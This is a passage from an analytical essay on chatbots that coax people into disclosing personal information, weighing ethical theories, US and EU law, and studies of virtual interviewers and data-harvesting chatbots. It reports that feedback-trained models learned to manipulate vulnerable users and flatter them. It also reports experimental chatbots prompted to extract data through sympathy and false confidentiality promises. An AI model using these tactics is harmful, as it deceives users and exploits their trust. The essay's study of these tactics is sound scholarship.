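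Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone manipulates another person if he uses a method to get her to do, think or feel something without caring whether it shows her any reasons she may have for doing so. The budgeting chatbot gives Maria a reason to answer by explaining that it needs her interest rates to work out a repayment plan. If a companion's designers choose a chatty confession because it gets more answers, and would have chosen it whether or not it gave her a reason, they influence her carelessly, even if she happens to have a good reason to answer.

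This definition applies to openly manipulative chatbots, but it does not show that their manipulation is wrong. Klenk intends it as a neutral description, and suspects that careless influence is often permissible, for example when parents deal with small children. A critic must still say what is bad about a particular case. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat the threat to people's autonomy, their ability to make their own decisions, as a deeper harm than financial loss. Barnhill, as the encyclopedia reports, suggests that in applied ethics it often matters less to agree on a definition than to identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether that feature is a problem. In Maria's case, that feature is a company's use of her fear and loneliness for its own ends.

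### Using one confidence to get the next

The legal scholar Ryan Calo argues in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) that firms that deal with customers through a screen can find each customer's own weaknesses, which gives them a reason to want personal information. One shopper, for example, buys what is popular, and another buys what is about to run out. Calo's argument extends the idea of "market manipulation", which Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar introduced in 1999 to describe how firms profit from customers' predictable errors, such as reading $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10.

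A firm can use personal information to exploit people, including by getting them to reveal more of it. Calo cites experiments in which people revealed more when a website looked casual or when a computer first offered a fact about itself. He imagines a computer that remarks, "I tend to be optimistic about life; how about you?" A person's answer would show the company which errors she is prone to. The company could use this knowledge to get her to reveal more, which Calo calls disclosure ratcheting. It could also sell a list of people who share her weakness.

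A ratchet differs from the loop that Steeves and Kerr described, in which a bot used what girls told it to imitate a friend better. It depends on what a company learns about how to influence one particular person. Suppose Maria tends to change the subject when the companion asks about money, but answers at length if it asks about her mother first. Once the system has learned this, each new question is harder for her to deflect, and she cannot take back the answers it learned from.

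Calo acknowledges that he was partly speculating and that these techniques have no effect on some people. That may not protect the others, since a company can try different versions on thousands of customers and see who responds. Firms that make language models now have a more direct way to learn about individuals. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that adapt to each user, but concedes that a model which knows a user's emotional vulnerabilities could choose the appeals most likely to overcome her resistance. The model could also gradually shift her preferences to suit its owner while seeming to serve her wishes, which the paper calls "preference laundering". This describes a capability and is not evidence that any company has used it.

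A machine's appearance and manner can exploit people too. Dishonest anthropomorphism is the use of humanlike features to take advantage of how people ordinarily respond to them. One example is a robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps filming, because people have learned that someone who looks away has stopped watching. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger's *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019) sorts such designs into types and identifies the harms they can cause. *Block that metaphor* (2018), a column about an early draft, explains that Leong and Selinger wanted engineers to use these types when building privacy into household robots. The columnist also criticised Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics for treating a robot as an independent being rather than "a projection of its manufacturer into our personal space".

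Maria's companion remembers what she tells it, including that her mother is ill. Among people, remembering this is a sign of caring because it takes effort. Storing it in a database takes almost none, so the companion's memory is little evidence of care, yet Maria may respond to it as she would to a friend's. Olof-Ors and Smit note that users typically know these programs are not sentient but form something like relationships with them anyway. Philosophy News' *The Precautionary Approach to AI* would allow AI systems only the humanlike qualities they absolutely need to perform their core functions. Under this rule, ChatGPT should not claim to be anyone's friend, though it need not be off-putting. The rule is harder to apply to Maria's companion, because its owner could argue that keeping her company is its core function and that it has to remember her mother's illness to do so.

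### Loyalty, and the setting in which someone confides

While theories of manipulation concern how the company gets Maria to talk, other writers start from the trust she has placed in it. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin compares online companies with doctors and lawyers. These professionals are fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to act in the interests of people who have to trust them. Their clients reveal sensitive facts, know much less than they do and can hardly check how they use the information. Balkin argues that companies which invite similar trust should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. These duties would be narrower than a doctor's, so a company could still make money from advertising, but it could not win people's trust and then use their information against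 them.

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The company behind Maria's companion would breach this duty by showing her a ruinous loan when she is frightened, even if it disclosed the practice on the opening screen. It would also breach the duty by designing the companion to dwell on her worst fears because those fears help sell advertisements.

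Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that such duties can work. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they argue that a company that makes its money from advertising cannot be loyal to its users when its directors also owe duties to shareholders. This is a serious problem for Balkin's version, which leaves the business model mostly intact. Richards and Hartzog could accept that their stricter version would make some business models unlawful. But a court would then have to decide what is in Maria's best interests, and a cheaper loan might help her.

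Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004 and developed in *Privacy in Context* (2010), avoids that question. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. To describe a flow, one must specify who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what terms it passes. A patient who tells her doctor about a rash has not agreed to tell her employer. In Maria's case, an advertising system receives what she wrote about her fears and debts, along with facts about her mother and her former husband, who never read the opening screen. Under contextual integrity, they have a complaint of their own, which theories about the manipulation of Maria do not give them.

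It is hard to decide which setting a companion belongs to. Passing the contents of a conversation to an advertising system breaks the norms if talking to a companion is like confiding in a friend or counsellor, but advertising is normal if it is like using a free website. Nissenbaum judges a new practice by starting from the nearest established setting and asking whether any departure from its norms serves that setting's purposes. A company that markets its product as a friend has little reason to object if critics choose friendship as the setting. The survey by Tran and colleagues gives those critics some support, since most of the users in it considered chatbot conversations sensitive. But contextual integrity offers little basis for judging how the company got Maria to talk. A companion that pleaded for her secrets every night and then kept them confidential might break no norm about where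 information goes, although Richards and Hartzog could still call it disloyal.

### The American unfairness test

Under American law, the FTC can act against a practice as unfair even if it deceives no one. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury. In *The Luring Test* (2023), Atleson, an FTC attorney, applied this rule to generative AI. He wrote that many chatbots are "effectively built to persuade" and gave two reasons why people may trust them too much. One is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answers because the machine seems impartial. The other is anthropomorphic design, such as the use of personal pronouns and emojis. People could easily come to think, he wrote, that they were talking to something that "understands them and is on their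 side". The post was a staff warning and created no new rule, but it told companies that manipulative design could break the law even without a false claim.

Maria's case would depend largely on what happened next. If she took the loan and lost hundreds of pounds, her injury would probably be substantial. If she only felt exposed, the case would be weak, because under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Calo distinguishes the distress of feeling watched from the harm people suffer when someone uses information against them, and the unfairness test is much better suited to the second kind of harm.

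The company's best defence is that Maria could have avoided the injury, since she had read the opening screen and could have closed the app or ignored the advertisement. But under the 1980 statement, sellers can also obstruct free choice by unduly influencing highly susceptible buyers, for example by selling sham cures to cancer patients. A regulator could argue that people who use a companion because they are lonely are similarly susceptible. The company would also point to the benefit of free companionship in the evenings. That benefit supports having some advertising, but it is harder to see why it would require showing people loans when they are most afraid.

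### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. The ban has applied since February 2025, when the European Commission also published non-binding guidelines on how to interpret it. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To prove a breach, a regulator must establish every element below.

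| Element of the ban | How the Act and the guidelines explain it | Maria's companion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | Both the system's maker and a business that uses it can be liable | Clearly met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Manipulative techniques aim to undermine a person's autonomy, or are of a kind that does so | Not met by matching topics; plausibly met by steering her towards her fears |
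| The aim or the effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | The influence must go beyond lawful persuasion | Arguable if the loan appears when she is too frightened to compare prices |
| The person takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken | There must be a plausible link between the technique and the decision | Taking the loan would count; telling the companion about it might |
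| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Harm can be physical, psychological or financial; its severity and the person's vulnerability both matter | Likely for a ruinous loan; doubtful for an embarrassing disclosure alone |

The Act does not require the influence to be hidden, since its preamble includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. This puts the legislators closer to Klenk than to Susser and colleagues. But the harm requirement excludes much of what worries critics of elicitation. A company could coax thousands of people into revealing their secrets and stay within the law if no serious harm was likely to follow. The preamble also states that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

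The next paragraph of Article 5 bans exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness is not on that list, so Maria's isolation would not qualify. Severe debt might, so the ban could still protect her because of her money troubles.

### Whether anyone has to intend it

An operator who writes "find out whether the user has money trouble" in a system prompt intends to extract information. But an AI companion could learn to pry without any such instruction. Suppose its developer trains it to keep people talking. If people stay longer when it makes a small confession and then asks a personal question, training will make it do so more often, even if the developer never thought about confessions.

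Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional, because people expect accidental influences on their decisions but not secret meddling. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, explains that Noggle also defines manipulative acts as intentional. On these definitions, it is doubtful that anyone manipulates Maria if the companion learned its habits in training. Klenk's definition gives a clearer answer, because her case is close to a textbook example of careless influence. The company aims to keep her talking by whatever method works, and its training score is based on minutes of conversation, whether or not she has any reason to stay.

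In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. Real people may respond differently, but the experiment shows that targeting can emerge without anyone asking for it. Commercial developers have seen a milder version of this problem. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that recent disclosures, including one by OpenAI, link learning from user feedback to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them.

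Researchers have responded by defining manipulation in terms of what systems do. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) includes among deceptive designs outputs that steer users towards "prolonged, repeated, or unintended interaction", a definition that does not mention anyone's purpose. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) from how far those tactics change what people believe and do (efficacy). Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. They did not measure how much people disclosed, but a companion's developer could use the same method to count how often the model pries after a user has changed the subject, and to test separately whether prying gets users to disclose more.

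Such measurements would also make it harder for companies to claim they didn't know. A company may not have intended its companion to pry, but if it finds out and changes nothing because users are staying longer, it has chosen to let the prying continue. Martin (2022), in *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice*, argues that firms already threaten people's autonomy and undermine the legitimacy of markets when they are merely in a position to manipulate them.

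The law mostly does not require proof of intent. The FTC does not need it in deception or unfairness cases. The European ban covers systems whose effect is to distort behaviour as well as those with that objective, even though it refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can also cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human ratings that rewarded them. This matters for companions because their prying is more likely to come from training than from an explicit instruction in a system prompt.

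### Whether ordinary warmth would be wrong too

If it is wrong to get people to talk by exploiting politeness and reciprocity, many ordinary people do wrong. Hairdressers chat about their holidays and ask about the customer's. A good host says something mildly embarrassing about himself to put a shy guest at ease. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen counts such behaviour as manipulation and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad, because human relations depend on it as a "social lubricant". Most philosophers would prefer a narrower definition, but they would still have to explain why the host's confession is innocent and the companion's is not.

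Calo answers a similar objection about salesmanship. A shop assistant may notice a customer's expensive watch and adjust her pitch, and an unscrupulous one may spot a weakness and exploit it. But she knows only what she can see and hear, and she can't rearrange the shop or change her face to suit each customer. Mass advertising reaches millions of people but mostly relies on weaknesses they share. Calo thinks digital companies are the first to combine personal tailoring with mass reach, which he calls "the systemization of the personal". Unlike the host, who puts one guest at ease, a companion can test thousands of confessions on millions of people and remember which one worked on Maria.

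A website can systematically tailor itself to individuals without wronging them, for example by enlarging its text for people with poor eyesight. Calo therefore proposes that regulators and courts intervene only where a company's incentives clearly diverge from its customers'. He compares such companies with estate agents who act for house buyers, since these agents know how much the buyer can afford and earn a larger commission if the buyer pays more. Some American jurisdictions therefore require them to deal fairly with buyers. In another of his examples, a company raises the price of flowers because it knows the customer has just had a fight with her spouse.

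This principle explains most of the easy cases. The host and his guest both want the guest to enjoy the evening. The budgeting chatbot needs Maria's figures to make the plan she asked for. The companion's owner, by contrast, profits from a loan that Maria would be better off without, and learned from what she confided when to offer it. Advertisements for gardening tools are harder to classify, and Calo acknowledges that people disagree about whether more relevant advertising serves the customer. A companion funded by subscriptions would not need lenders, but its owner would still gain if Maria became too attached to cancel.

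Calo argues that diverging incentives should raise concern only when combined with systematic personal influence. Every seller wants a higher price than the buyer does, so a standard based on diverging incentives alone would condemn almost all commerce. Calo admits that many borderline cases would remain, but points out that courts already have to decide when influence is "undue" and when a contract is "unconscionable".

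Even so, someone has to judge what is in Maria's interest, and that is harder than the loan advertisement makes it seem. If a month of evening conversations gave her the courage to open the bank's letters and call a debt adviser, she benefited from being drawn out, even though the company was also selling advertisements.

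## The view that drawing people out is often good for them

Maria might never have called the debt adviser if the law had forbidden companies to coax people into talking. People often hide drinking, debts and suicidal thoughts from those who could help, because they fear what others will think of them. A machine that asks skilfully may help them talk despite that fear. Anyone who considers this benefit important will want the law to punish companies for misusing what people tell them, but to allow skilful questioning.

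Medicine offers the clearest examples. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues describe a cancer patient who keeps quiet about side effects because she worries that her oncologist will cut her radiation dose and the cancer will progress. The oncologist can't adjust the treatment properly without knowing about them. Computers have long helped with this problem. In a 1973 study the paper cites, people answered a computer's questions about suicidal thoughts more honestly than they answered traditional assessments. A 1996 review by Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler found the same pattern more widely, and most strongly for illegal or stigmatised behaviour. But patients also say more to someone they get on with, and a form can't sympathise. A virtual interviewer might combine the privacy of a form with a sympathetic manner.

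### The virtual interviewer

Gratch, Lucas and their colleagues at the University of Southern California tested this in 2014 with SimSensei, an animated character that interviews people aloud. The character began with easy questions, such as where the person came from, moved on to symptoms, and finished with happier subjects. It nodded, said it was sorry to hear bad news, and asked for more.

The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. They told a randomly chosen group that a computer ran the interviewer, and told the rest that a person in another room was watching and choosing its lines. They separately varied whether a person actually controlled it, so some people who thought nobody was listening had a hidden human operator. Afterwards, everyone filled in questionnaires about how much they had feared the interviewer's judgement and how hard they were trying to make a good impression.

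People who believed they were talking to a computer scored 16.5 on fear of judgement and 56.3 on impression management, against 18.6 and 59.8 for those who believed a human was operating it. Both gaps are modest, at roughly a third of a standard deviation. Whether a human was really operating it made no detectable difference to either score. One participant who knew about the operator complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

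The analysis covered only 154 people. The researchers excluded others, mostly for giving the wrong answer when asked who controlled the interviewer, so the result applies to people who believed what they were told about this. The questionnaires measured how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed, although in the journal article on the same experiment, observers rated the computer group as more willing to disclose. In *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, Hatmaker wrote that people are "far more likely" to confide in a virtual human than in a real one. The experiment couldn't show that, because every participant talked to the same animated character.

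American soldiers returning from deployment complete a health form that goes into their military records, and many fear that admitting to trauma will harm their careers. In a follow-up study, *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) asked 24 members of the National Guard about three symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. On average, the soldiers reported 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on an anonymous form and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer.

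A second study, of 126 soldiers and veterans, found a much smaller difference, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Participants reported an average of 1.05 symptoms on the anonymous form and 1.21 to the interviewer. The difference was clear only among people with milder symptoms, whose average rose from 0.17 to 0.53. Everyone had completed the form first, and it allowed only yes or no answers, while the interviewer invited open ones. Either the order or the answer format could explain some of the increase, so the interviewer's friendliness may have contributed less than Lucas and colleagues suggest.

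### Later failures and language models

Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, found that people were less willing to open up to a chatbot than to a doctor, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question of whether they ever saw or heard things others didn't. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 for a doctor in person, 4.23 for a doctor typing through a computer and 3.85 for a chatbot.

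The difference between the chatbot and the typing doctor was not statistically significant, and many people who saw the doctor's messages thought they came from a machine. Nobody actually disclosed anything. There is firmer evidence that people preferred the idea of a doctor in the room. This is compatible with the virtual-interviewer study, since someone may prefer talking to her doctor in person but, when using a screen, prefer that no stranger is watching.

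Chatbots built on language models have produced mixed results too. In *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, by Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), 132 adults in Britain and China completed a standard depression questionnaire alone and again in conversation with a chatbot. The two scores typically differed by one point out of 27, so the chatbot drew out little that the form had missed. But it seems to have helped in other ways. Of the 75 people who compared the two, 53 had more confidence in the chatbot's score, and they mentioned its explanations and supportive tone.

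In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 interviewees felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they did not feel observed, but some gave shallower answers because they had no human listener to keep interested. Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) felt at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with an AI interviewer as with a human one, though only six in its second survey felt more comfortable with the AI. Machines seem to make some people more candid about some subjects, which matters in a clinic even if most patients would talk as freely to a nurse.

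### Whether talking leads to help

England's health service has used a chatbot called Limbic Access to help people refer themselves for talking therapy. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (2024), by Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, studied 129,400 patients. According to The Loh Down on Science's *Bot Therapy*, referrals rose by 15 per cent at services with the chatbot, more than twice the rise elsewhere. They rose by 29 per cent among ethnic minorities and 179 per cent among nonbinary people. The study was observational, so other differences between the services may have contributed, and its authors worked for Limbic. Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing whom Wigmore quotes, wants evidence that easier access also leads to good treatment. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* provides some, reporting that patients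 who used the chatbot waited less, dropped out less and were more likely to recover.

Disclosure also does not always lead to help. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested a system that alerts clinicians when users of the wellness chatbot Sona show signs of suicidal thinking. In its second phase, 172 of 650 participants triggered alerts. Fifty of the 284 alerts came from conversation, and most of the others came from a fixed questionnaire. Clinicians first tried to contact participants within about 12 minutes on average but reached only 73 of the 172. Many services have no such clinicians. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, reports a test in which none of 29 commercial chatbots responded adequately to suicide risk.

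The evidence that chatbots help people by keeping them company is weaker. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, especially if they disclosed more. Unhappy people may confide more, so the chatbots may not be the cause. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* found that people felt closer to an AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. Believing that the listener is a machine may help someone admit to a symptom, but it seems to weaken the feeling of closeness.

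### What a marketer can offer in return

Defenders of commercial elicitation can point to a different kind of benefit. In *Learning from the Dark Web* (2019), Thomaz, Salge and colleagues predicted that privacy tools would spread until companies could no longer track most customers. They divided future customers into "Buffs", who let companies track them, and "Ghosts", who don't. They advised companies to use chatbots to engage both groups, and to persuade Ghosts to volunteer the information that trackers could no longer collect.

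In return, customers would get recommendations that fit their needs and spend less time searching. The chief executive of a travel company told an interviewer that its chatbot replaced the average traveller's 20 searches with one conversation. Thomaz and colleagues describe this trade as follows.

| | Buffs | Ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| What the company knows beforehand | Demographic details, past purchases and behaviour across devices | Nothing about the individual |
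| What the chatbot collects | Answers, clicks and signs of emotion | The same |
| What the company keeps | The full history, attached to the person | Anonymised data, pooled with other Ghosts' |
| What the customer gets | Replies tailored to her alone | Replies tailored to people like her |

They also say that designers should not use humanlike features to deliberately mislead people about privacy, and that a chatbot may need to explain why it asks a question, how the company will use the answer and what will happen to the data. A company that followed this advice would treat Maria better than one that tracks her browsing, since she would at least know that it wanted something from her.

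However, the same article recommends techniques that work whether or not the offer is good. It suggests that a chatbot disclose something first, move gradually from superficial subjects to intimate ones, and have a personality or ethnicity like the customer's. It explains that such features produce "mindless" responses, because people apply the habits of human conversation to a machine without thinking. The company doesn't need to rely on these habits if Maria wants the recommendations enough to share her data to get them. If it does need to, her answer is poor evidence that she thought the exchange worthwhile.

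### Choice, speech and cost

Thomaz and colleagues appeal to adult choice. They think customers weigh privacy risks against benefits, and that companies may legitimately improve the benefits. Steve Klein made the argument more simply when he called ActiveBuddy's bots "fully opt-in". Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, provide some support. In their survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults, people who saw more benefits in a health chatbot were more willing to tell it things, and people who saw more risks were less willing. They were also less inclined to use one for sensitive conditions than for milder ones such as anaemia. These adults were selective, but they were judging written scenarios, not talking to a sympathetic chatbot that asked them to go on. The argument is also weaker for people who don't know what their data is worth, which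 Thomaz and colleagues concede is true of many consumers.

The free-speech argument is mainly American. In *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that laws against passing on true facts about people restrict speech, and that the Constitution rarely permits them. Jane Bambauer's *Is Data Speech?* (2014) argues that collecting data should also be protected, and that protection might cover a chatbot's questions.

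Some people want the law to punish the misuse of personal information but not the asking. Volokh's argument supports them on asking, but it also protects much of what they call misuse. If Maria's shopping companion sold her name to lenders, for example, it would be passing on a true fact. Volokh accepts that courts may enforce promises of confidentiality, so an operator whose chatbot said "this stays between us" could not rely on his argument, but an operator that promised nothing might be free both to ask for information and to sell it.

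Restrictions can also make useful services worse or more expensive. Thomaz and colleagues expect that customers who withhold their data will spend more effort finding what they want, while companies fall back on mass marketing. In health care, restrictions could lead to missed diagnoses. SimSensei and HopeBot chat with people to build rapport before asking about symptoms, and a strict rule against humanlike warmth might forbid this. How much that would harm patients is uncertain, because HopeBot's scores barely differed from the form's and the studies of soldiers could not isolate the effect of rapport.

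### Where the answers go

Much of the benefit depends on who receives the answers. In an earlier study that Lucas and colleagues cite, soldiers who completed an anonymous form reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as soldiers in general reported on the official form. Soldiers filling in the official form were hiding symptoms from an employer that could act on their answers. They might well have hidden them from a virtual interviewer too if it had reported to the same employer.

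The answers don't have to stay inside the service, though, as long as they go to people who will use them for the user's benefit and the user knows about those people. Sona's system could help a suicidal user only by telling a clinician, and the app told participants beforehand that someone might call. Lucas and colleagues propose virtual interviewers for financial planning, where clients under-report their debts. Maria could gain a great deal by telling a planner about the £6,000, but if the same interviewer worked for a lender, her honesty could cost her money.

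A company can get this candour without deserving trust. In the virtual-interviewer study, believing that nobody was listening relaxed people just as much when somebody was. Weisband and Kiesler had described the feeling as "an illusion of privacy". A companion that secretly sells what people tell it may therefore collect as much personal information as an honest one until someone exposes it. The exposure could also frighten people away from honest services, which gives defenders of elicitation their own reason to want harsh penalties for misuse.

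### Telling a helpful question from a harvesting one

Maria could not tell from SimSensei's question about sleep who wanted the answer, just as she could not tell the budgeting chatbot from the shopping companion. If each question came with an explanation of why it was being asked, she could at least hold the company to that explanation.

Defenders can answer that patients can't read a doctor's motives either. Societies deal with this through duties of confidentiality, inspections and penalties, without banning a good bedside manner. Designers can also let people reconsider what they have disclosed. *Disclose with Care* (2026) tests an interview chatbot that points out sensitive details after the conversation, so that people can edit them before sharing the transcript. This would protect Maria from her own openness if the company actually deleted what she removed.

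The comparison with doctors is a good one, but it does not justify leaving all skilful asking unrestricted. Penalties for misuse work only if someone discovers the misuse, and Maria would see a loan offer without learning which conversation had prompted it. Professional ethics also governs what a doctor asks. A doctor who questioned a patient about her savings to help a friend in insurance would have done wrong even before telling the friend anything. Defenders could accept a similar limit, under which a chatbot asks only for what its service needs. The budgeting chatbot and HopeBot could work almost as well under this limit, but it would hardly restrain a companion chatbot, because its whole service is conversation.

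## How much more people tell a chatbot built to ask

Critics of elicitation assume that a friendly chatbot gets people to say things they would otherwise keep to themselves, and so do defenders who hope patients will confide in one. If friendly questions got no more out of people than blunt ones, the two sides would have much less to argue about. It also matters whether the answers are true, since a company learns nothing about its customers from invented birthdays.

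Researchers began testing this long before language models. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) had computers ask consumers for intimate information. Reciprocity, with the computer disclosing information about itself first, and the order of the questions both affected whether people gave it. A second experiment suggested that such exchanges can change how people later behave as consumers. Within two years, the writers of the chatbot ELLEgirlBuddy were using reciprocity on teenagers.

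Chatbots that share something personal first have since had the same effect in other experiments, according to the review of earlier work in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026). But the benefits depend on whether the chatbot's remark is relevant and whether the user finds it appropriate. Most of these chatbots weren't designed to obtain particular information, so the experiments show that people reciprocate but not how much a company could learn this way.

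### Four ways of asking

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports the first systematic experiment on language-model chatbots built to extract personal information. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and told them only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot. Participants could talk about anything they liked. The researchers excluded 98 people who failed attention checks, hardly used the chatbot or gave the same answer to every survey question, which left 502.

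Each person talked to one of twelve chatbots, which combined three freely available models with four kinds of system prompt. The benign chatbot just held a conversation. The direct chatbot asked openly for personal information. The user-benefit chatbot dealt with the user's request before asking. The reciprocal chatbot did the same but also expressed sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, avoided judgement and assured users of confidentiality.

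The reciprocal chatbot both expressed sympathy and promised confidentiality. On the false-pretences view these differ, because sympathy need not involve any false statement, while a promise of confidentiality from a company that harvests data is a lie. The experiment tested them together, so it can't show whether people responded to the sympathy or to the promise.

The researchers counted disclosures with a program called NuExtract, which searched each conversation for 103 categories of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. One of them also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results closely matched the program's (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Participants also answered questions about how risky and trustworthy the chatbot had seemed and whether they had given it false or incomplete information.

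| | Benign | Direct | User-benefit | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details collected | Almost none | Most | About as many as direct | Fewer than direct or user-benefit, more than benign |
| Trust, compared with the benign chatbot | – | Lower | Lower | No detectable difference |
| Whether its questions seemed relevant and justified, compared with the benign chatbot | – | Less so | Less so | No detectable difference |
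| Share of 40 confirmed cases of false data | 3 | 16 | 17 | 4 |

Zhan and colleagues had expected the user-benefit chatbot to collect the most, because people often trade privacy for something useful. It collected no more than the direct one. This may be because the two behaved alike, since 54 per cent of the direct chatbots dealt with the user's request before asking for personal information, without being told to.

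The benign chatbot rarely asked for personal information, so the gap between it and the three malicious chatbots mostly measures the effect of asking at all. Comparing the malicious chatbots with each other is a better way to judge manipulation, because they asked about equally often. Of these, the warm one collected fewer details than the blunt one.

The largest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, collected more personal information than the two smaller ones, but participants thought it no more intrusive. It was also better at conversation. When one person claimed to like dancing with squirrels, it called this an interesting hobby, mentioned that there are over 200 species of squirrel, and asked whether the person shared this "squirrel-filled life" with family or roommates. Graeff's warning about jokes applies here, because a program that counts the hobbies people disclose might well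 include this one.

### Fewer answers, but truer ones

People who talked to the direct and user-benefit chatbots were more likely to report giving false or incomplete information. Such self-reports may be unreliable, so Zhan and colleagues compared a sample of them with the age, country and other details that participants had already given to Prolific. They could check the details of 41 people who admitted to faking, and 40 of them had done so. Of 20 people who said they had been truthful, 17 had been. Most of the 40 confirmed fakers had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbots (see table).

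These people were hiding facts from the chatbot that they had already given to the company running the website, so they were probably reacting to how the chatbot asked rather than trying to protect the facts. Participants found many of the blunter questions irrelevant, abrupt or too sensitive. Many participants answered anyway, and some protected themselves by making up answers.

The reciprocal chatbot seems to have removed people's wish to lie. One participant said its way of talking "made me feel comfortable enough to share more information about my concerns". If a lender's chatbot had bluntly asked Maria what she owed, she might have lied and typed £500. She told the shopping companion the truth because nothing in the conversation gave her a reason not to.

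It is unclear which chatbot collected more true information, because the researchers counted every detail, including false ones. Suppose a direct chatbot gets ten details from the average user, four of them invented, and a reciprocal one gets seven, one of them invented. Both have collected six true details, but the reciprocal chatbot's record is worth more to a buyer, who usually cannot tell which details are false. The real numbers could favour either chatbot.

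People trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the benign one, even though it had the same purpose as the direct one, so participants who felt comfortable were not necessarily safer. Critics who think exploitation is wrong even without a lie can cite this result, since the people the chatbot had put at ease had the least reason to complain. Defenders can cite it too, because a doctor's chatbot needs true answers more than many answers, and a sympathetic manner seems to produce true ones.

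Reciprocity can also fail. A minority of participants found the reciprocal chatbot's stories about other people artificial, though none complained about its supportive tone. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a robot also talked about its supposed conversations with other people, but some participants did not think it was sharing anything about itself. One wanted it to share first, and complained that it was "just like trying to trick me into talking". Another explained reciprocity by saying that people mention their favourite colour in the hope that others will mention theirs.

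### Chatbots compared with a form

To compare a chatbot with a form as a way of collecting personal information, Zhan and colleagues recruited another 50 people and offered them an optional form before a promised conversation with a chatbot. The form had fourteen boxes for facts such as age, religion and income, and one for anything else that might help to personalise the conversation. People could fill in some or all of it, or click a button to skip it.

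Only 12 of the 50 (24 per cent) gave any information. The researchers compared this group with people who had talked to the two chatbots that collected the most information, both running on the largest model. The user-benefit chatbot got 39 of 40 people (97.5 per cent) to disclose something, and the reciprocal one got 40 of 43 (93 per cent).

The conversations also contained much more detail than the form responses. Three people wrote something in the form's open box, and the longest answer was about loving their family and enjoying books. One person who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice told it that the couple had met at 16, that they would marry at the beach in August with the family there, and that "my mom was actually against it and still is". Neither this person's mother nor Maria's had agreed to share any information.

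The gap between 24 and over 90 per cent is so large that a chatbot almost certainly gets more people to disclose something than an optional form does. But several features of the comparison probably widened it:

- The researchers recruited the form group separately and did not assign people at random to a form or a chatbot.
- They compared the form with the two most successful of their twelve chatbots.
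- The form had a button for declining everything at once. A chatbot user had to turn down each question separately, and many people find that awkward.
- The form appeared before the chatbot had done anything for anyone, whereas the chatbots could ask in the middle of a useful conversation.
- A person counted as disclosing if she gave a single fact, and a chatbot had many chances to get one.

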